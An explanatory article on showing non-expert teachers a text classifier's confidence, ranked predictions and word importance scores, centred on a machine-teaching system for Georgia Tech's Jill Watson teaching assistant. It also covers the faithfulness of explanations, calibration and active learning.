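# Showing non-expert teachers a text classifier's confidence, top predictions and word importances

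## What a non-expert teacher needs to see of a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. Its teacher is the person who trains it by labelling examples and correcting mistakes. The teacher knows the subject but doesn't need to know how the program learns. Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant for online classes from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses a classifier to sort each student's question into one of 26 types before answering it. "How do I turn in assignment 1?" belongs under submission, and a question about how long an exam will take belongs under estimated time. Anyone who has run the course for a few terms can sort these questions quickly. *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) describes a system built to let such a person teach the classifier directly.

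After labelling fifty questions, the teacher will want to know whether the classifier can now recognise a question about submission or only responds to the word "assignment". Three displays can help the teacher judge this. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to a label, usually the most probable one. Ranked predictions are the few most probable labels, in order. Word importance is a score for how much each word in the text affected the result.

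### How a classifier learns from labels

The classifier computes a probability for every label a text could have, and the probabilities add up to 1. The question about turning in an assignment might get 0.62 for submission, 0.21 for estimated time and 0.17 spread over the other 24 types. The classifier then outputs "submission" with a confidence of 0.62. This doesn't guarantee that 62 in 100 predictions with that confidence are right. How closely confidence matches accuracy is called calibration.

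Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the classifier uses to compute these probabilities. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct label of each labelled example more probable. In the simplest classifiers, every word has one weight per label, and the weight linking "turn" to submission rises as more submission questions contain that word. A large neural network has millions of weights, and none of them stands for a single word. In both cases, a new example shifts weights that other texts also depend on. Burges, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, called added training data "a clumsy tool for a delicate task" because it can turn correct predictions into errors.

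Labelling is slow, so many projects use active learning, in which the classifier's output determines which examples the teacher labels next. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the texts with the least certain predictions. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the predicted probability of each label and the sum runs over all labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely, about 4.7 bits for 26 labels. The teacher labels the chosen texts, the algorithm retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology and found uncertainty sampling dominant in the 33 recent projects they examined.

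With a large language model, a subject expert can describe the categories in a few sentences instead of labelling a training set. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini sorts comments this way. The expert still has to find out what the classifier gets wrong. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build filters for YouTube comments by labelling, by writing rules and by prompting a language model. Prompting generally produced the best filters soonest, but the results often stopped improving within five minutes. Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but could not define one. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but putting an intuition into words is still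 difficult.

### Machine teaching

In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argued that the teacher's side of this work should be a discipline of its own. They defined its goal as making the teacher more productive, whereas machine learning research tries to make the learner better by improving algorithms. They drew on experience at Microsoft, where one round of building a model took weeks. The owner of a problem would write labelling guidelines, send out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling, discover that the guidelines were wrong, and then wait for a machine learning expert to choose an algorithm and for engineers to adjust its inputs. They estimated that the world had tens of thousands of machine learning experts and tens of millions of people who understood some subject well enough to teach it.

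Simard and colleagues' remedy was to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the algorithm. They compared the learning algorithm to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a particular machine. Programmers rarely need to know how their compiler works. A teacher would supply labels, chosen examples and useful properties of the text through one fixed interface, which would work with any algorithm that accepted those inputs and returned predictions. If engineers swapped the algorithm, the teacher might have to teach some more, but in the same way as before. Simard and colleagues accepted that this approach sacrifices some accuracy, since an expert who tunes an algorithm for one purpose will always beat a general-purpose setting. They also saw little need for machine teaching where labelled data is practically unlimited, as in predicting clicks.

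Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos studied 24 novices in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*. The novices watched about 15 minutes of training videos, passed a quiz and then had 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles. The classifiers were judged by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right articles and leaving out the wrong ones. The median was 0.22 for novices working alone, 0.24 for novices given on-screen tips and 0.29 for three experienced machine teachers. The novices came fairly close to the experts, but nobody built a good classifier in the time, and three experts are too few to estimate the gap reliably.

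### What the machine shows and what the teacher gives back

Taneja, Sikka and Goel describe teaching as a two-way exchange of machine state and feedback. The machine state is everything the interface shows the teacher about the classifier's current condition, and the feedback is everything the teacher gives back, whether a label, a mark on an important word or a decision to skip an example. The quality of the feedback depends on the machine state, because a teacher who can't see a mistake will not correct it and may spend time on things the classifier already gets right.

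*Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022), a companion paper, turns this into advice for designers. The designer first decides how the learning algorithm will use feedback, then which tasks the teacher must perform to produce it, and then what the teacher must see to perform each task. The look of the screen and the training of teachers come last. A display therefore belongs on the screen if it reveals a limitation that the teacher can address in the current task. For choosing examples, the paper recommends showing the scores that active learning produces. Information about the classifier as a whole suits labelling in bulk, and displays about a single text, such as word importance, suit detailed work on it.

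The rest of the advice concerns how much to ask of teachers. Broad tasks should come before fine ones, so the teacher picks a label before judging words. Marking the words that matter and marking the words that don't should be grouped together, because both require looking at the word importance scores. Giving teachers more freedom makes the task more complex. The paper's web interface accepts replacements for single words only, which keeps the task simple but prevents a teacher from offering "Wall Street" for "New York Stock Exchange". New teachers need a thorough walkthrough of the interface, with examples, but don't need a lesson in machine learning. All of this advice draws on earlier systems, a pilot study and the experience of building the interface. The full user experiments were still under way, so it is best treated as informed practical judgment.

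### Displays that need only queries

Taneja and colleagues also recommend that the machine state be model-agnostic as far as possible. A model-agnostic display needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. In each query, software sends the classifier a text and records the probabilities it returns. One query is enough to show confidence and ranked predictions, but word importance requires more queries because the software must alter the text and record how the probabilities change. Word importance computed this way is also a post-hoc explanation, which means that a procedure separate from the classifier explains the prediction after training.

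Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for explaining a classifier from the outside, without relying on its internal workings. Developers can then use the most accurate classifier, however complicated. The display can use words even if the classifier works on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Replacing the classifier is easier because the people who read the explanations have nothing new to learn. Readers can also compare classifiers of quite different design. The paper uses the same kind of bar chart to explain how a simple word-weighing classifier and a neural network each judged the sentence "This is not bad."

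For teaching, the strongest of these arguments is that the classifier is easy to replace. Training can start with a small, fast classifier that updates after each example and switch to a larger one later, without changing the teacher's screen. But the display describes only the classifier that was queried, so if a fast stand-in produces the scores and a different model goes into use, the teacher has been studying the wrong model.

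A method that works from outside the classifier shows the teacher that the output moved when a word changed, but the teacher has to guess at the mechanism. In the neural network's chart for "This is not bad.", both "not" and "bad" count as positive, although only the two together make the sentence favourable. A chart with one bar per word can't show that. Ribeiro and colleagues note that explanations of single texts can contradict one another, because a flexible classifier may use the same word differently in different contexts. They add that turning a teacher's objection into a change in the classifier is harder when the software has no access to its parts. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey, also describes sampling variability, which means that methods that depend on random alterations can give different scores on different runs.

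One alternative to querying a classifier is to build one that a teacher can read. Burges and colleagues built a classifier from patterns that a teacher writes and edits, and all of it fits on one page. It matched a standard machine learning service at detecting an intention to buy something in a thousand requests to Microsoft's assistant Cortana, but this was one narrow task and the comparison was with 2016 methods. Another is to open up the model and explain what is inside. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a tool that does this with a language model for people outside the field. Its users scored above chance on everything it was designed to teach, but a comparison with a tutorial in the field's own vocabulary was inconclusive. Neither approach works unchanged on every classifier a developer might choose, which is the reason to accept the limits of queries.

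### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation matches how the classifier behaves, while a plausible one convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two. They also argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model reasons, and then they would not need the explanation.

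A hypothetical system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful to the classifier.

A display that misreports which words the classifier relied on can harm a teacher more than most users. Suppose the classifier files a question under "submission" because of the word "assignment", but the display highlights "turn in". The teacher sees the expected words and approves the prediction, so the fault remains. If the display had highlighted "assignment", the teacher could have noticed the fault. Confidence and ranked predictions mostly avoid this problem because they are the classifier's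 actual output. They can mislead a teacher about how often the classifier is right, but not about what it computed.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought no explanation could be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is, so that people could judge whether it is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

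### The decisions a teacher faces

**Which example to teach next.** Simard and colleagues doubted that uncertainty sampling could find kinds of examples a classifier had never been trained on. In their example, the teacher of a recipe-page classifier searches for "source of proteins" and discovers recipes for insects. If the classifier is confidently wrong about such pages, uncertainty sampling will not select them. However, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's own choices of what to label were not the best in many fields. Wall and colleagues watched six experienced teachers combine both approaches. Most began with keyword searches, all used uncertainty sampling to refine the boundary between labels, and they then looked for texts that the classifier would get wrong. When an algorithm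 chooses the examples, it helps to show teachers which ones it chose. People who tried the labelling tool in *DALL* (2026) valued a plot that marked the examples active learning had selected.

**Whether to trust a prediction.** A teacher who only labels examples for a model learns little about how far to trust it. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 36 people taught a model to predict incomes from census records, once with an early model and once with a mature one. Those who only supplied labels rated their trust at 3.1 out of 5 for models that ended about 67% accurate, and at 3.0 for models that were about 80% accurate. Those who also saw each prediction and the weight of each factor gave ratings of 2.4 and 3.0, so they trusted the more accurate models more. Each group had only twelve people, and the data were tables, not texts. A list of weights may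 not satisfy a subject expert. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) observes that engineers treat a ranking of influential factors as a sufficient explanation, while the expert wants to know why one factor outweighs another and what would happen if it changed.

**What to correct.** A wrong prediction can come from a wrong label, too few examples, or a distinction the classifier cannot make. Each cause needs a different remedy, and Simard and colleagues would have the teacher check the label first. Labels are sometimes wrong because teachers change their minds. Someone building a classifier for gardening pages may include botanical gardens at first and exclude them later, so the early labels conflict with the later ones. If the label is right, word importance can help the teacher find the cause. For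 example, when "assignment" has most of the weight in a misclassified question, the teacher can add questions that contain the word but belong to other types.

**When to stop.** In the projects that Romberg and colleagues surveyed, 39% stopped when the budget ran out and 30% after a test on labelled examples held back from training. Only 3% relied on a person's assessment. Teachers often have no held-back set. The experts in Wall and colleagues' study described a rough substitute in which the teacher fetches ten unseen texts that the classifier accepts and counts how many it got right. Only one of the six experts found time to do this in a 35-minute session. Some such count is necessary because impressions of progress are unreliable. When Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to review a text classifier's topics and the words it treated as relevant, participants thought it grew more accurate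 as they went on, although its accuracy had not changed.

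## A teaching system that shows all three displays

The 2022 system by Taneja, Sikka and Goel shows teachers a classifier's confidence, its ranked predictions and the importance of each word, and turns their feedback into new training sentences. They built it for the question classifier in Jill Watson, which answers students' questions about coursework. After the classifier labels a question, a second component finds the relevant assignment or exam and looks up the answer in a table with a row for each piece of coursework and a column for each kind of information. If the label is wrong, a student who asks how to turn in assignment 1 could be told how long it takes.

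Goel, Sikka and Gregori (2021), in *Agent Smith*, estimated that building Jill Watson took about 500 hours in 2016. They cut this to about 25 hours by generating training questions from templates such as "When is the {object}?" and filling the gap with names from the course. But templates repeat a limited set of phrasings, and a teacher can supply others. Taneja and colleagues started with 766 templates, which produced about 28,100 questions. They trained the first version of the classifier on 5,600 of these and kept the other 22,500 as the pool of questions for teaching.

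### One session, step by step

The software begins the session by ranking the pool of questions. For each question, it takes the classifier's probabilities for all 26 labels, drops every label below 1% and computes the entropy of the rest. The cut-off prevents many very unlikely labels from making a question look more confusing than it is. The teacher sees the questions with the highest entropy first and can accept or skip each one.

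Suppose the next question is "How do I turn in an assignment?" Before accepting it, the teacher sees the five most probable labels and the confidence for each. If the confidence for "submission" is already much higher than for the other labels, the classifier would learn little from the question, and the teacher can skip it. One of the two teachers in the experiment skipped slightly more questions than they accepted and spent about a second on each skip.

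The teacher enters the correct label, "submission", and then gives feedback on the words, a step that ordinary labelling doesn't include. The system shows an importance score for each word, which it computes by deleting the word and measuring how much the probabilities change. With these scores visible, the teacher marks the words that are irrelevant to the type of question, then the words that determine it. In the published example, the teacher marks three words as inconsequential and two, "turn" and "in", as important.

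The system next proposes replacements for each important word. These come from BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words; WordNet, a database of synonyms; and a tool that lists the forms of a word. BERT's suggestions for "turn" include "participate" and "qualify", which fit the sentence but change what the student is asking. The teacher ignores those and approves "turn over", "give", "submit" and "put". The system stores the approved words and offers them first the next time "turn" needs replacing.

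Finally, the software generates new training sentences with the same label. It swaps each important word for its approved replacements, so the training data includes new ways of asking about submission. It also swaps each inconsequential word for BERT's three most likely substitutes, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on the original word. Because the system replaces one word at a time, some sentences are odd, such as "How do I submit in an assignment?" For one teacher, the system generated an average of 16 variations per example.

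### The stand-in model

Taneja and colleagues used two classifiers. During the session, the system used a bag-of-words perceptron, a simple classifier that weighs words and ignores their order. The perceptron ranked the questions and supplied the word importance scores. It retrained in six to nine seconds, and a teacher needed about ten seconds to label a question, so the displays could keep up with the teaching. For the reported results, the researchers used DistilBERT, a neural network that is 40% smaller than BERT and interprets each word in the context of the others. DistilBERT was already trained on general text, and they fine-tuned it by training it further on the teaching data.

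The researchers do not state which classifier produced the five displayed predictions. It was probably the perceptron, since the ranking already required its probabilities for every question, while DistilBERT would have needed retraining after each example to stay current. Either way, the word importance scores came from the perceptron, which stood in for DistilBERT. The perceptron gives "turn" the same weights in "How do I turn in an assignment?" and "Whose turn is it to present?", whereas DistilBERT can distinguish the two uses. A teacher could therefore spend time correcting errors that only the perceptron makes and miss some that are specific to DistilBERT.

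Simple classifiers and neural networks often rely on different words. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the important words of several classifiers on restaurant reviews, film reviews and fake hotel reviews. For one review of a burrito restaurant, they used the same query-based method to find the ten most important words for BERT and for a linear classifier, which weighs words much as a perceptron does. The two lists shared only "and", "fresh" and "favorite". Across the three tasks, the simpler classifiers had more important words in common with one another than with the neural networks.

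Showing the stand-in's reasons only when both classifiers predict the same label is not enough to solve this. Lai and colleagues found that, on the fake reviews, a linear classifier and a neural network shared no more important words when they agreed on the label than when they disagreed. All three tasks had only two labels, and the comparison left out scores from deleting single words, so the size of the mismatch in Jill Watson's case is unknown.

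A stand-in can work well when it is more similar to the model it represents. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, used small language models to explain the predictions of large ones. They measured fidelity by how accurately a simple model built from the word scores predicted the large model's outputs on altered copies of a text. The small models' explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from the large model, at as little as 12% of the cost.

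Their method checks the stand-in before using it. For a sample of texts on which both models agree, the software computes

d = q(stand-in) − 0.9 × q(large model).

The check keeps sampling until it is 99% confident that the average of d is above or below zero, or until it has tried 50 texts. A stand-in that passes may explain only those texts on which its prediction matches the large model's, and the large model handles the rest. A perceptron differs from DistilBERT far more than one language model differs from another, so the 90% figure can't be carried over, but the designer of a teaching system could still run the check on a few dozen texts and choose a different stand-in if the first one fails.

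The stand-in also affects which examples the teacher sees. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work by Lowell and colleagues in which examples selected by one model sometimes helped a different model less than random examples would have. To avoid this problem, Tsvigun and colleagues use a compact copy of a large model to select the examples. People label them, the large model learns from those labels and then labels the rest of the pool, and the software discards the labels that look wrong. The final classifier, which can be of any type, learns from everything that remains. Jill Watson's classifier had no such remedy, but DistilBERT's error rate was still 11.2% lower, in relative terms, with examples in the perceptron's order than with examples in random order.

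The system also limits the harm from misleading word scores by turning the teacher's marks into labelled sentences, which any classifier can learn from, rather than using them to adjust the perceptron's weights. A misleading score can still draw the teacher's attention to the wrong place, but a sound label or replacement is just as useful to DistilBERT whichever model prompted it.

### Results

The first two authors did the teaching themselves. One taught 205 examples in 315 minutes and the other taught 216 in 174 minutes. Taneja and colleagues tested the classifier on 317 hand-labelled questions from real use of Jill Watson. For comparison, they simulated ordinary labelling by adding questions from the pool in random order, and active learning by adding the most confusing questions first.

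The taught classifier's error rate was 14.9% lower, in relative terms, than that of a classifier trained by ordinary labelling, and 4.2% lower than that of one trained by active learning. Elsewhere in the results, an 11% relative rise in errors equals 3.15 percentage points, which implies that the taught classifier was wrong on about 29% of questions, compared with about 30% for active learning and 34% for ordinary labelling. The advantage over active learning is therefore roughly four of the 317 test questions, which could be due to chance. The advantage over ordinary labelling, about 16 questions, is less likely to be due to chance, but active learning alone achieved most of that improvement.

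Teaching an example took one author about eight times as long as labelling it, and the other about four times as long, so it is fairer to compare the methods over equal amounts of human time. On that measure, ordinary labelling was ahead at first, because a random selection covers more kinds of question while active learning tends to pick similar ones. Teaching achieved the largest reduction by the end. The faster teacher gained about as much per minute as the slower one, so the slower teacher's extra care over each example had no obvious benefit.

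Taneja and colleagues also made 16 variations of each example by inserting, deleting and swapping words at random and by substituting synonyms. The error rate was 11% higher with these than with the sentences generated from the teacher's feedback, so the teacher's knowledge evidently added something that more sentences alone could not.

### Which feedback mattered

The experimenters ran ablations to find out which parts of the feedback were useful. They removed one part at a time and retrained the classifier, using only the slower teacher's data. The simplest version used the teacher's choice of examples and the labels, but no feedback about words. Adding variations of the inconsequential words reduced errors slightly. Adding variations of the important words as well, with replacements that BERT and WordNet both suggested, increased errors slightly. The error rate was lowest with the replacements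 the teacher had approved. A dictionary synonym is often wrong in context, and a person who knows the subject can see that immediately.

Approving replacements was also the slowest task, taking 72% of the time the teacher spent on word feedback, compared with 19% for marking inconsequential words and 9% for marking important ones. When the experimenters accounted for time, the full version did about as well as the reduced versions. In an hour, a teacher might do equally well by skipping the replacements and labelling more questions.

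Taneja and colleagues suspect that the simpler methods would stop improving sooner because they never add new wordings. As evidence, they report that their best taught classifier made fewer errors than one trained on all 28,100 template questions. The difference was 0.94 percentage points, or about three test questions, so this evidence is weak. The taught classifier had also learned from 5,600 initial questions as well as the 200 or so that the teacher worked through.

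Word importance is meant to help the teacher mark words, but in the ablations the marks did little until the teacher also approved replacements. Approving a replacement requires knowing how students phrase their questions, which none of the three displays shows. The predictions were most directly useful for skipping examples, but the ablations could not measure that benefit because every version used the same selection of examples.

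### Why the displays cannot take the credit

The experiments don't show whether the displays helped, because nobody taught the classifier with them hidden. The simulations of ordinary labelling and active learning involved no people, and the ablations reused feedback from a teacher who had seen everything on the screen. The gains could have come entirely from the extra questions the teacher answered, and a teacher might have given the same answers without seeing any scores. Testing this would require two groups of teachers doing the same tasks, one with the displays and one without.

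Taneja and colleagues acknowledge that the two teachers, who were authors themselves, knew the technical details of the system and how they would measure its success, which may have favoured it. Both were also machine learning researchers, who could interpret probabilities or word scores more easily than the course staff for whom such a system is meant. The experiment did not measure mental effort. Only labelling may be more tiring than teaching, because a person has to take in four to eight new examples in the time it takes to teach one.

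### Later work by the group

In the group's web version of the system, teachers train a classifier to sort news articles into four categories. Taneja and colleagues describe an opening list that shows each confusing article with its current prediction and highlights words that may be important, so the teacher sees some of the classifier's reasoning before choosing an example. The screen also shows the classifier's accuracy on a test set. The thesis abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Karan Taneja* (2026) describes later user studies with 30 and 124 people, but both tested an assistant that answers questions from a textbook. The abstract includes no study of the teaching interface.

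Jill Watson no longer needs a classifier of this kind. The older version ran in a Georgia Tech course until autumn 2022, and a version based on a large language model replaced it in autumn 2023, according to *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2024). In *Jill Watson* (2024), Taneja, Maiti and colleagues explain that the new version sorts questions by prompting ChatGPT with a description and one example of each category. This method requires no training, but they found that it worked better with a few distinct categories than with many.

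The group's more recent research gives people the job of correcting a language model's labels. In *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, Taneja and Goel (2024) used GPT-3.5, now well out of date, to sort questions about air travel into 17 types. It mislabelled 29.8% of the training questions. They trained a small classifier on these labels and flagged questions when the classifier gave the assigned label a low probability. The method also corrected some labels automatically and left out doubtful examples. After checks on 22.5% of the questions, the small classifier came within one percentage point of the accuracy it would have had with perfect labels. The confidence scores were useful for finding mistakes, but the corrections came from the dataset's original labels, so the experiment did not test how people would respond to the scores.

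## Confidence and ranked predictions

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for label k, exp(z) is 2.718 raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a student's question a score of 4 for submission, 3 for estimated time and 2 for grading. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 82.1. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67.

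Softmax magnifies differences between scores. A label one point ahead of another is 2.7 times as probable, and a label five points ahead is 148 times as probable. Training can therefore push confidence close to 1 by scaling up the scores, without changing which label comes first.

### What a ranked list adds to one number

Two questions can have the same confidence but need different responses from the teacher. In this example with five labels, the top label has a probability of 0.50 for both questions.

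| Ranked probabilities | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 nats |
| 0.50, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.39 nats |

The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Entropy rises as the probability spreads more evenly across the labels. It is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms, and its maximum for five labels is 1.61 nats.

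When two labels share almost all the probability, they may overlap. The teacher can check whether their definitions differ, and then add examples that show the difference. When one label has half the probability and the rest is spread evenly across the others, the uncertainty is more general. More examples of that kind of question may help, or the question may not belong under any of the labels.

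The choice of measure also affects which question active learning selects. Selecting the question with the lowest confidence doesn't separate the two. Selecting by smallest margin picks the one whose top two labels have similar confidence, while selecting by highest entropy, as in the Jill Watson experiment, picks the other. A teacher who sees only "50%" can't tell why the software chose a question.

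A list of the top five labels out of 26 also omits the probability assigned to the other 21. If the five add up to 0.60, the rest share 0.40, which a line for "all other labels" would show.

### Calibration and its repair

If a classifier makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. A teacher who doesn't check them will miss 30 errors instead of the 10 implied by the display. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p, a share p of its predictions are correct.

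The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Software sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

In this formula, nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose the same classifier also makes 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The two bins have gaps of 20 and 5 points and hold the same number of predictions, so the ECE is the average gap, 12.5%. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Both the ECE and the diagram can hide problems with individual labels, because overconfidence on one label can cancel underconfidence on another in the same bin.

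Guo and colleagues found an ECE between 4% and 10% for most of the neural networks they tested on images and documents. They linked overconfidence to large networks with few restraints on their weights. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce its measure of error by making the network more confident in those predictions. Accuracy on new examples can keep improving while the probabilities become less reliable.

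Their most effective correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 4, 3 and 2 become 2, 1.5 and 1, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Software chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held back from training. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same and the teacher sees the same ranked list with different confidence values.

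Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1% on news articles sorted into 20 categories, and from 6.6% to 1.8% on film reviews sorted into positive and negative. It made no useful difference on another set of articles, where the ECE was already below 1%. The researchers had 2,259 held-back articles for the 20 news categories, far more than someone starting to teach a classifier will have.

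The held-back examples must also resemble the texts the classifier will be used on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier research in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. Jill Watson's teaching questions came from templates but its test questions came from real students, so a temperature fitted to the template questions might not have suited the students' questions.

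### Why calibration is hard to check early in teaching

At the start, a teacher has few labels to check the classifier's confidence against, so a well-calibrated classifier can look overconfident by chance. Suppose 20 predictions have 90% confidence and 16 are correct. A perfectly calibrated classifier would get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight. If 70 out of 100 such predictions were correct, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap.

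Small samples also tend to inflate the ECE. Each bin has a random gap between confidence and accuracy, and these gaps add up instead of cancelling because the formula ignores their signs. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions each time. The standard calculation with 15 bins consistently gave large errors. They recommend using bins with equal numbers of predictions, which reduces the inflation.

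*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect with a small language model, DeepSeek-8B. Across repeated samples of 50 examples, ECE averaged 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With 500 examples, it averaged 24.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The full dataset had only 771 examples, so the larger samples overlapped heavily, which makes their results look somewhat more stable than they are. Comparing two classifiers is even harder. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examined five standard tests for language models and concluded that only the largest, with 14,042 questions, could be used to compare calibration reliably.

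Active learning adds a second difficulty because the labelled examples are not a random sample. Uncertainty sampling leaves the teacher with few labels for confident predictions, the ones that need checking before anyone relies on them. The classifier has also trained on the labelled texts, so its confidence on them is a poor guide to new ones.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) tracked calibration over successive rounds of labelling. On handwritten digits, with the least confident images labelled first, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 12.3% a quarter of the way through to 3.3% at the end. On a harder set of photographs, it fell only from 34.5% to 27.8%. Confidence was therefore least reliable early on, when it was already being used to choose which images to label. All of these tests used images, so the figures may not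 carry over to text.

Temperature scaling worked poorly in this setting. When Bui and colleagues held back a fifth of the labels to fit the temperature, the classifier had fewer training examples and its accuracy dropped significantly. Their own method uses labelled examples with similar predicted probabilities to estimate how wrong the confidence is for each unlabelled example, then selects the examples with the largest estimated error for labelling. A quarter of the way through the digit task, this method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.9%.

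*ActiveLab* (2023) recalibrates in every round, on the grounds that overconfidence reinforces itself when a classifier's output determines its next training examples. It uses cross-validation, which means training the classifier several times and leaving out a different part of the labels each time, so that every label is used for both training and checking. This improved several active learning methods, but the labels still come from the examples that active learning selected.

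More training data does not reliably improve calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a classifier trained on different amounts of data labelled by a language model. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with the smallest set and by 6.6 points with the full set. A simpler classifier, based on counts of short word sequences, had an ECE of 12.3% with the smallest set and 15.9% with the full set. Results varied about as much between repeated runs as between training set sizes, so these figures show no dependable trend. At the smallest size, there were only 14 examples for fitting the temperatures.

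To check whether confidence matches accuracy, the teacher can label a random sample of real texts before active learning starts and never train on it. With 100 such texts, the teacher can compare average confidence with overall accuracy, without grouping predictions into confidence bins. If accuracy is about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, so the teacher could notice a gap of 20 points but not one of 5. Until such a sample exists, it is better to present confidence as a rough ranking of texts than as a success rate.

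### When no label fits, and when training is too thin

A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary texts can still give a high probability to a label when the text fits none of them. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −4, −5 and −6 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as scores of 4, 3 and 2. The display would look the same even if the low scores meant that every label was a poor match. A student's message to Jill Watson about a lost password would still get 26 probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them might be high.

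The teacher could add a label for "none of these", but the classifier would need examples of it, and no set of examples can cover everything a student might write.

Probabilities also hide the reason for uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish uncertainty in the thing itself from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. One of their examples is a coin toss, where nobody can do better than 50% however much they know about the coin. Another is the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who has to guess whether it means head or tail may also be at 50%, but a dictionary would settle the matter. (It means head.)

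A text classifier can give its top two predictions similar confidence, such as 0.50 and 0.45, either because a question is ambiguous or because the classifier has had too little training on that sort of question. For example, "How long do we have for the exam?" could be about the length of the exam or the time left before it, and people who label it may reasonably disagree. More labels will reduce uncertainty that comes from too little training, but a teacher who keeps labelling ambiguous questions will spend a lot of time for little gain.

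A single list of probabilities can't distinguish a lack of evidence from good evidence that the labels are equally likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A classifier with no evidence must still divide that total among the labels, and if it divides it equally, the list is the same in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast this with a set of possible answers. Adding an answer to a set expresses less knowledge and leaves the other answers as they were, whereas raising one probability forces another down.

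Training several classifiers on different samples of the teacher's labels can help distinguish ambiguous texts from texts for which there is too little training data. If four classifiers all give two labels 0.50 each, the text is probably ambiguous. If two give the first label 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05, the average is still 0.50, but their disagreement suggests that the training data isn't sufficient to determine the label. The method needs only the classifiers' outputs, but it multiplies the training time. It can also fail on a very unfamiliar text, since all four classifiers may make the same confident mistake.

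Another way is to measure how close a text is to the training examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a method that does this separately for each label and returns every label with enough similar examples. If it returns several labels, the text is ambiguous, and if it returns none, the text is unlike any of the training examples. The designer has to decide how similar the examples must be, and the estimates usually need a lot of data, which a new classifier doesn't have.

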